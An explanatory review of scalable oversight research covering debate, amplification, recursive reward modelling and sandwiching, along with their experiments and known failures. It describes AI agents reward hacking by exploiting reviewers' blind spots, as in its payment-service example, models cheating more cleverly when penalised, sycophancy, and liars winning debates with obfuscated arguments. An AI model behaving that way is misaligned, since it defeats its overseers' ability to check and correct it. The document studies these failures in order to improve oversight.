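# When debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision can be expected to pay off

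## Why people need help checking AI work, and what has been proposed since 2018

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems reliably when their work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. Its best-known proposals are debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which side wins. Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a stronger model on labels made by a weaker one.

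Researchers proposed debate and amplification in 2018 and weak-to-strong supervision in 2023. All three have led to published results, but whether they have led, or will lead, to a payoff (a measurable gain in how well developers train or check real AI systems) depends a good deal on which systems are considered.

### How training depends on the reviewer

The need for such methods arises from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two or more answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they match the choices under the rule

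P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The original model then answers new requests, and training shifts it toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether an answer is true or a program works affects this procedure only through the person's choice.

Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to speed up its payment service. The agent returns 3,000 changed lines across forty files, with a clear summary, and every test passes. Part of the speedup comes from removing a lock that kept two requests from accessing the same account at once. Without the lock, customers will occasionally be charged twice when the service is under heavy load, a condition the tests don't cover. A reviewer who has an hour reads the summary, samples a few files and approves the change. The same reviewer would probably have given a lower rating to a slower version that kept the lock.

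Reviewers' random mistakes do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Mistakes that reviewers share do more damage. If reviewers as a group miss faults that appear only under load, the reward model comes to score those faults as harmless, and further training moves the agent toward the faults reviewers miss. The result is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in training without doing what the developers wanted. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that tend to earn undeserved reward. It also cites 2025 work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF encouraged answers that were convincing but wrong.

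Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute until 2026, used the board game Go as a comparison in a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad Go player, because it learns moves that work only on that opponent, and it loses heavily to a strong one. A reviewer whose skill stays the same while the model improves is like that fixed opponent.

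Catching some of the faults is not enough either. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, has warned that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In the payment example, a reviewer who rejects every change that deletes a lock may end up with changes that keep the lock but leave it protecting nothing.

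Developers can replace the human reviewer with an AI model, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This solves the problem of volume, but the work is still just as difficult to check. Kenton and colleagues expect companies to use a previous-generation model to judge the next one, so the judge would be weaker than the model it judges. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two on the task in question.

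### Work that people can check, and work that they cannot

People can often tell good AI work from bad. An engineer who knows concurrent programming and has a free afternoon can find a missing lock in AI-written code, and the developer can then correct the training data. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers it fairly easy to oversee systems less capable than people, because a person can read the transcript, find what went wrong and fix it. The main difficulty in such cases is that experts have too little time to review all the code that AI writes. An oversight method that helps them is useful for training today's systems, and a developer can measure the gain directly, for instance by planting known faults in code and counting how many reviewers catch with and without the method.

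Other faults are ones the reviewer would never find alone but can recognise once they are pointed out. If a critic (a model that looks for faults in another model's answer) identifies the two lines where the lock used to be and supplies a pair of requests that produces the double charge, the reviewer can run the requests and see the double charge. Confirming a fault is usually easier than finding one, and much of scalable oversight depends on that difference.

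This kind of help would matter most around the handover, when AI systems do alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) that people no longer check result by result. Before then, people need grounds for believing that the research is sound, even though it will arrive faster than they can read it. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026 to automate alignment research, considers the ability to tell real progress from apparent progress the key to that effort.

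No person can check some AI work, even with help. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who has pursued a research programme on debate at New York University and Anthropic, gives the example of a model that proposes candidate drugs for a new disease by combining evidence better than any human could. His own approach requires the human judge to fully understand why an answer is right, and he concedes that it fails wherever the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. To supervise systems that are superhuman in every area, people would need some reason to trust the procedure even where they cannot follow the result. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had this ambition from the start in *AI safety via debate*, and supported it with a mathematical analogy in which a judge with limited resources settles questions far harder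 than any it could verify directly. Success on such work would be the most valuable and the hardest to demonstrate, because by assumption nobody knows the right answers.

Researchers disagree about whether people can still reliably supervise current AI systems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many present methods rely on this. Once people can't, he expects alignment work to resemble improving a score on a test that one can neither look at nor fully trust. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that reliable human supervision at scale is arguably already gone. Yet he finds that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have grown more capable, though too slowly for the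 rising stakes. Part of this disagreement is probably about quantity, since a person can still read almost any single transcript but nobody can read them all.

### Testing oversight before superhuman systems exist

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to run experiments on supervising superhuman AI, even though no one would have the correct answers to check such a system's work against. She called it sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts score the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, and the experts provide the correct answers that would then be missing. Cotra's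 example was testing whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or a medical text.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the suggestion into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it behaves well, and the experts then say whether they were right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that succeeds in the inner loop at the first attempt, since with a real superhuman system there would be no expert to report the mistake.

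Their own trial was deliberately simple. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with a 52-billion-parameter dialogue assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice exams in specialised subjects. The others came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

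| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, direct answer | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates, no five-minute limit) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with an unreliable assistant did clearly better than either did alone, a result the design needed to be worth pursuing. Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer twice, and asked for quotations they could look up when working with the stories.

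The trial also left out much of what makes oversight hard. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they never had to work out whether they could trust their method. The researchers did not retrain the model, and they used existing answer keys in place of experts. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, beating the model. The design required participants to be less capable than the model, but dropping these two also made it harder to see cases in which assistance does not help. On MMLU, the assistant's direct answers were no better than the participants' own, so the gain there came more from combining their different knowledge than from supervising a more capable model.

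The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. The pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A supervisor who is wrong about one time in five when nearly certain is a poor source of training signal, and the participants could not tell which answers were wrong. The design also needs experts who are better than the model, so it can be used on fewer tasks as models improve.

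### The record from 2018 to 2026

Most experiments on these proposals came after the sandwiching trial. Much of the chronology comes from the literature reviews by Kenton and colleagues and by Carro, Mester and colleagues, the latter in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

- May 2018: Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate.
- Later in 2018: Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on human feedback help people to judge the next model.
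- 2020: Beth Barnes, working with Irving's former team at OpenAI, identified obfuscated arguments in debates between people: long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.
- 2022: Parrish and colleagues ran the first debates on reading comprehension, with human debaters. Judges became no more accurate.
- 2023: Burns and colleagues, from OpenAI's Superalignment team, introduced weak-to-strong supervision.
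- 2024: Khan and colleagues, and a separate group under Zachary Kenton, ran larger studies with language models as debaters. Debate helped most reliably where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.
- 2025: Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate, that is, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.
- June 2026: Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched a nonprofit named Sequent, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported. It soon became Resolution, and later announced a grant of $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs.
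- August 2026: Kenton and colleagues published what they describe as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking in RLAIF.

Most of this work uses questions whose answers the researchers already know, and measures how often a judge answers correctly after reading arguments from models not trained to debate. For instance, Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges across experiments in which Claude Opus 4.5, without further training, either debated a copy of itself or argued alone for one answer. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because known answers make scoring possible. But they say the methods are most needed where no such answers exist, as with summaries of long documents or of a coding agent's activity, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values.

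Studies that train language models as debaters are rarer. Under the heading of scalable oversight, Kenton and colleagues discuss only three besides their own: two on reading comprehension, by Radhakrishnan in 2023 and Arnesen and colleagues in 2024, and one on mathematics, by Wells and colleagues in 2026. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, one of the smaller models in Google's 2025 range. All four studies were research experiments, not part of building a frontier model. Theoretical work has had no more influence on practice. According to Resolution, no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

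It is harder to establish what the companies do in private. Irving told 80,000 Hours he believes that, since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they have trained models partly against models' own critiques of their answers, though he was not at a company in that period and does not know for certain. If he is right, the companies already use a method related to these proposals, but without the trained opponent that debate relies on. He counts scalable oversight as one part of the leading companies' plans, alongside character training and close monitoring, and says that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale. Leike says his researchers at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard tasks with no clear-cut right answer and made little progress. Their best guess is that the tasks of this sort for which they have labels do not benefit from reasoning.

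## Amplification: building hard answers from easier ones

A person with several assistants can often answer questions that neither the person nor any one assistant could answer alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) builds a training method on this idea, called iterated amplification. The method is meant for tasks such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can demonstrate the right choice, a quick human judgment may be far from the best one, and it takes about ten years to see how well a design works.

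### The training loop

The method involves a person, H, and the model in training, X. One round goes as follows.

1. H receives a question and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and writes the next one, and this repeats a fixed number of times.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train X to give that final answer directly, without sub-questions. This step is distillation: training one model to give directly the answers that a slower process produced.
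5. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the next round begins.

At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H and learns only the simple answers that H can give unaided. Once X can supply those, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns these answers too. Because no external score defines a good answer, X has to learn what counts as one from how H splits questions and weighs the replies. This includes value judgments, such as how much convenience for passengers is worth a given cost. To reduce the human time needed, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict H's sub-questions and final answers, and use it to generate the training data.

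To find out whether the 3,000-line change to the payment service can charge a customer twice, the reviewer might ask which functions write to an account balance, which of those functions two requests can reach at the same time, what happens to the balance if they do, and whether a later step would catch the duplicate charge. If each question splits into four, and this continues for five levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 questions at the bottom, about one for every three lines of code. Someone then has to answer the 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 questions above them by combining answers from the level below, so the whole tree takes 1,365 steps.

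With distillation, nobody has to run that tree. Let M₀ be a model that can answer the bottom questions. The developers train M₁ to imitate a person who can call M₀ four times, then M₂ to imitate a person who can call M₁ four times, and so on. Each training example takes four calls plus the work of splitting the question and combining the answers. After five rounds, one call to M₅ gives the same answer as the full tree, provided that each model imitated its target accurately.

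### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles, with a short hand-written algorithm in the role of the human.

| Task | What the model had to find | Calls to the splitting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many repeats of one fixed shuffle of 64 items | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 linked definitions | 6,000 |
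| Union find | The label belonging to a point's connected group, among 64 points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over every input that fits a pattern | 10,000 |

The algorithm split the question of where an item lands after 32 shuffles into two steps, first where it lands after 16, then where an item starting from that place lands after 16 more. Questions about a single shuffle were always answered correctly.

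The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an identical model trained on correct answers, although it needed about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of examples with correct answers, which would be too expensive if an expert had to write them. Splitting a question was much easier to learn than answering it, which is why the numbers in the last column are small.

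The main finding is that training can remain stable when the model's target depends on its own earlier answers. Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks into parts. In its announcement of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI said it planned to use real people later.

### Recursive reward modelling: assistants that help to evaluate

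In the 2018 experiments the model learned by imitating an answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) keeps the recursion but uses the assistants to help people judge answers. In this method, called recursive reward modelling, people first train an agent A₁ by ordinary reward modelling, on tasks that they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them to judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps them to judge A₃, and so on. An assistant never has to do the task it helps to judge. If A₂ writes a fantasy novel, A₁ might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person then uses those notes to score the novel.

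This works only if evaluating is easier than producing, so that each assistant has a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps to judge. In Leike and colleagues' notation, an agent trained with plain reward modelling looks for an x such that φ(x) holds, where φ is a check that the person can carry out. One level of recursion extends this to problems of the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which means finding an x that passes the check for every y. In the payment example, x is a code change, y is a pair of simultaneous requests, and φ(x, y) holds if the pair causes no double charge. The person couldn't try every pair, but with an assistant trained to find the worst one, they need to check only that pair.

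The list of things to evaluate also has to be complete. If the assistants report on speed, readability and test results but not on how the code handles simultaneous requests, training will favour fast, readable changes that lack the lock. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions, which helps to the extent that the second agent notices what the first missed.

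### Factored cognition: people in place of the copies

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied whether people can do complex thinking in small self-contained pieces, each handled by someone who knows little about the rest. It called this factored cognition. If people can't work this way, there is less reason to expect that a person working with copies of a model could do so.

Ought (2018) built a tool called Relay, in which participants took turns on a shared workspace under a strict time limit. In one trial that autumn, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems, each spending ten minutes on a problem before passing on their notes and code. In 48 hours of combined work, they started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. On one problem, a faulty line of code went uncorrected through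 a chain of 41 players, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it. The players had no practice at working this way and many chains were short, so the trial is weak evidence against splitting problems among workers in general. It does illustrate a drawback of making every worker start from scratch.

Ought (2020) then turned from producing answers to checking them. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotations, and another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

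| What the judges could see | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Sub-claims with quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

In the last row, only one false claim was accepted, but Ought chose the pass marks for each row separately, after seeing the data. Under two other settings it reports for that row, only 60% of accepted claims were true and accuracy fell to between 55% and 59%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The data don't establish that adding sub-claims improved on quotations alone, and amplification depends on a gain from extra levels.

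### Summarising whole books

In the largest experiment, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used human feedback to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and usually reached a summary of the whole book after three layers of combining.

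Human labellers worked on one step of the tree at a time, writing a summary or comparing two from the model, without reading the book. On average, a labeller took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, together more than 50 times as long as a single step. The team estimated that in the time it took to produce 100,000 labels, labellers could have covered at most 2,000 books by reading them in full.

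Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries were still much worse than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events.

A model trained only on the first branch of the tree, meaning the opening passages and one combining step, did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every level. Feedback on small pieces therefore carried over to a task that the labellers never judged in training, but feedback from higher levels, where the recursion should have been most useful, brought no further improvement. The final full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues had no good explanation.

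### Whether tasks split

Some knowledge is lost when a text is split into pieces. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, where a detail matters only in light of the ending, and slow-building resentment, where each sign is too minor to appear in a chapter summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and their model reported a marriage proposal because it lacked the context showing that he wanted a dance. Ought found similar cases, including a review that called activists "kids" and "brats", which made a claim about high-school students look true. The evidence against the claim was scattered across the whole review, and no short quotation could convey it.

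Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, raised the harder case of a forecaster who expects rain because it feels like rain. That judgment rests on long experience and may not break down into sub-questions. Ordinary machine learning is good at such judgments, so a supervision method that can't handle them will lose out to methods that can. Irving sketched a way to let debaters appeal to a model trained on examples, but considered it impractical in that form.

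Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a question need not be efficient and only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model being trained can already learn from them, and it can find a more holistic way to the same answer. Human organisations outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of a model trained only to answer the question they are given should not have. Interactions between the parts can be handled as a separate sub-question. In OpenAI's example of defending a network, one sub-question covers attacks against servers, another covers attacks against routers, and a third covers how the two might combine.

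This answers the charge of inefficiency well. But the copies of X must keep helping the person in every round, at the limit of what X can do, because X stops improving once the person with copies does no better than X alone. Neither Ought's trials nor the book summaries showed gains that grew with depth.

### Whether errors stay contained

If each of the 1,365 steps in the payment example is right 99% of the time, and any single mistake spoils the final answer, the chance of a correct result is 0.99¹³⁶⁵, or about one in a million. Real trees tolerate more errors because many sub-answers matter little. Still, Wu and colleagues found that whole-book summaries scored well below any of the individual steps. They also found that labellers agreed less when the summaries were less coherent, so errors damaged the human feedback as well as the output.

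Redundancy is the natural remedy. If three copies answer every question and the majority decides, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of a correct final answer rises to about two in three. The 2018 puzzles used a simpler safeguard, in which the algorithm returned a question mark when sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Accuracy on those puzzles fell only slightly with each added level. Leike and colleagues also propose using groups of agents and agents trained to find mistakes, though they leave open whether errors accumulate.

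The majority-vote calculation assumes that the copies make independent mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so more votes would not correct a blind spot about locks. A person who can go back to the source has a better chance of catching it. Wu and colleagues wanted to let labellers consult the book when the summaries seemed contradictory, but they did not because the models could take only short inputs and labellers would have had more work.

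### Whether distillation preserves the intended behaviour

While the tree exists, a reader can trace any claim in the final answer to the lines of code behind it, but distillation discards the tree. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may solve the task in a completely different way from the person who split it. The model could agree with the amplified answers on every training question and differ from them elsewhere. A reader would have no reasoning steps to check for this, because the model was trained to answer without them.

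One reply, from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), is to combine amplification with a second check, intermittent oversight. Each time the training target changes, the person working with copies of the model examines the model itself. Together, the person and the copies should be somewhat more capable than the model they examine, but they need tools for seeing what happens inside a neural network. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), preventing deceptive behaviour in recursive reward modelling also depends on how well people can use such tools.

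Irving added that a model trained purely by imitation stays closer to human behaviour than one trained to maximise a score, but doubted that imitation alone would be enough. There is little evidence on distillation. It worked on the puzzles, where the test questions resembled the training questions. Wu and colleagues did not try it because a single model for whole books would have needed a far longer input and saved little computation.

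### What survives in current practice

Step-by-step grading keeps the most usable part of amplification. A grader scores each step of a solution separately, so nobody has to judge the whole solution at once. Ought moved in this direction in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a project on answering science questions. A developer splits the task by hand, compares the output with known answers, finds the step that failed and splits it further. Most of the gain came from helping the model use long texts. Models can now take in a whole novel at once, so that reason for splitting tasks has weakened, but the results still need to be checked.

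Developers also train models on the results of their own longer reasoning. When developers use an answer key or a set of tests to choose which results to keep, the method is closer to expert iteration, which was used to train the game-playing program AlphaZero, than to amplification. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference is that expert iteration has an external objective, such as the rules that determine who won a game of Go, whereas amplification is meant for tasks without one. If longer reasoning gives no better answers, as Leike's team at Anthropic suspected of its hard-to-score tasks, there is no improvement to distill. The closest descendants of recursive reward modelling are the critics that help human graders.

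### What amplification would need at each capability level

For today's systems, amplification has to beat the simpler method of having one capable model read everything and report to the reviewer. A fair trial with planted faults would give both methods the same amount of computation and compare them as the tree grows from one level to two and three. The book experiment suggests that splitting can be worthwhile even without better judgments, because it saves so much of the reviewers' time. This benefit is largest when the parts are nearly independent, so it doesn't extend to faults like the missing lock unless someone thinks to ask how the parts interact.

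Around the handover, people could spot-check AI research, as Ought hoped non-experts would eventually do with complex arguments by experts. Spot-checking a tree takes little work, since following one path from the top question to the bottom takes six steps instead of the 1,365 needed for the whole tree. Random checks like this would reveal a high error rate but would probably miss a single decisive flaw, because a random path has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching any given bottom question. Debate is meant to improve those odds by having an opponent choose the path. After distillation, developers would also have to keep running the full process on a sample of questions to check that the trained model's answers still match.

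Trust in superhuman systems would have to rest on an argument instead of trials. Leike and colleagues compare this argument to a proof by induction: if each agent is aligned and errors stay bounded from one level to the next, the last agent is aligned too. Nobody has established that bound for a realistic task. Irving guessed in 2019 that these methods can align systems much stronger than the judge if the judge's reasoning and morality are above some threshold, and that otherwise they achieve nothing or end in disaster. He thought humans were somewhere near the threshold, but he was not satisfied with his attempts to model it mathematically.

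## Debate: the rules, the proofs and the known failures

In debate, a second AI system chooses which path the judge follows through an argument, and training rewards it for finding a flaw. Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game between two agents, Alice and Bob.

1. Alice and Bob receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
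4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said more that was true and useful.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, so training makes each agent better at winning.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. Once trained, the model can answer users' questions without needing a debate over each one.

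Alice and Bob debate whether the change to the payment service can charge a customer twice. Alice says it can't, and Bob says it can. Alice argues that every write to an account balance passes through a check that rejects duplicates. Bob replies that the code for retrying a failed payment skips this check, and points to the line. Alice says that a retry starts only after the first attempt has closed. Bob then supplies two requests, a few milliseconds apart, for which the retry starts too early. The judge runs them, sees the double charge and rules for Bob, having read one line out of 3,000. If the change had been safe, no such pair would exist and Alice would have won.

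### Why the game might favour truth

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A false case has to withstand any attack, so the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The rules increase this advantage. An agent loses if the opponent refutes any one of its arguments, even if its others sounded good, and it also loses if it changes its answer. Human debaters would find these rules harsh, but without them the judge would have to hear every argument and counterargument on the question.

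The rules suit arguments in which each step depends on the one before. They suit accumulated evidence less well, because ten weak signs can add up to a strong case even if one is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggested that agents state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the agent overstated it, but expected people to find such debates hard to judge.

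### What the PSPACE result means

The mathematical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The same program can settle harder questions when the debate has more moves.

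| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) | P |
| One move by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A move by Alice and a reply by Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number of moves that grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In a debate with a single reply, Alice wins if she has a move x that passes the judge's check whatever reply y Bob chooses. One level of recursive reward modelling has the same form. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which ideal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that it is far larger than NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check.

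Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range. She correctly gives four for 1–8, so she has to give three for 9–16, where there are only two. Bob picks 9–16. Alice splits it into one for 9–12, which is correct, and two for 13–16, which is not. Bob picks 13–16. She correctly gives one for 13–14, which leaves one for 15–16, where there are none. Bob picks 15–16, and Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob. The judge has only had to do four small additions and test one number. For a range of about a trillion numbers, forty splits would be enough. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

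A judge may not need to understand the subject. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, the agents disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. They narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others that both agents accept, and the judge can check this without knowing what the terms mean. Bowman's approach would not allow this, because it requires the judge to fully understand why an answer is right. If this method works outside mathematics, debate could be used for the superhuman work that Bowman excludes.

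The theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Bob can pick the false half only because he knows the true count. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Current models are also far from able to sustain the long debates the theorem allows. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the models' accuracy decays after a few turns of arguing back and forth.

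### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six random non-black pixels. An honest debater argued for the true digit and a liar for a false one, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel each. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits better fitted those pixels. The table gives the judge's accuracy in per cent.

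| How the judge's pixels were chosen | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| By debate, with the liar free to change the false digit | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| By debate, with the liar naming the false digit in advance | 85.2 | 88.9 |

In the last row, an image counted as correct only if the honest debater beat all nine false digits. Making the liar commit to one claim, as the full game also does, accounted for just over two-thirds of the gain with 4 pixels and about half of it with 6. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing black where an 8 would have a stroke.

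The experiment favoured honesty more than a debate in language would, because the debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them. A search program, rather than a trained debater, chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself, so the experiment didn't test whether training would find good play.

### Obfuscated arguments

The theorem assumes that one of the agents can find any flaw in an argument. Experiments with people showed how much the result depends on this assumption. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran the experiments and wrote them up with Christiano in 2020. She had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. Irving recalled on the podcast that Barnes found ways for a dishonest debater to win, changed the rules to prevent them and ran more debates, until she found a way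 to win that she could not prevent.

The liar would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but was false, and neither debater could say where it went wrong. The honest debater might say there was surely a mistake somewhere, but the liar could answer that an opponent who knew of a mistake could point to it.

Suppose such an argument has 100 steps, only one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. If the honest debater has to challenge a single step, they have a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a sound argument of 100 steps would look the same to everyone in the debate. If the judge rejected both, honest debaters would lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish.

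A model may be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at producing the counterevidence that would defeat it. Irving expects this problem to extend beyond debate, probably to amplification and other methods in which models help supervise models, once people can no longer supervise reliably.

### Debaters with limited computing power

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. In Carro and colleagues' summary, both debaters run in polynomial time and try to convince a verifier that is even more efficient. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that this line of work extends guarantees like those of the PSPACE theorem to more realistic debaters. The honest debater must still be able to do the reasoning the question requires. If finding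 the flaw in an opponent's argument would take an impractical amount of computation, the honest debater is in the same position as Barnes's volunteers.

The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. As the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it, Alice, the prover, splits her case into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The researchers set the rewards so that obfuscation should not be a winning strategy for Alice.

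Probabilities give Bob grounds to doubt the conclusion of the 100-step argument without naming a mistake. He can't find the false step, but he can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In the same example, if Bob gives each step 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance that the conclusion holds rises to about 90%, and he may have no way of telling which figure is right. The guarantee against obfuscation therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the outcome. When a question is unstable, the protocol returns no answer. This avoids certifying a falsehood, but a true claim that depends on a long chain of steps gets no answer either. How much this matters depends on how many real research questions are stable, and UK AISI had no evidence on that when it described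 the protocol.

UK AISI also left open whether polynomial-time algorithms can play both roles. Another gap is that Alice can change what a term means from one subclaim to the next. An older technique, cross-examination, penalises such inconsistency, and UK AISI hopes a later protocol will combine the two. In June 2026, a year after co-writing the protocol, Irving said there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

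### How much the judge has to read

A sound protocol could still take too much of people's time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore studied debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and the debate combined to reach the right verdict.

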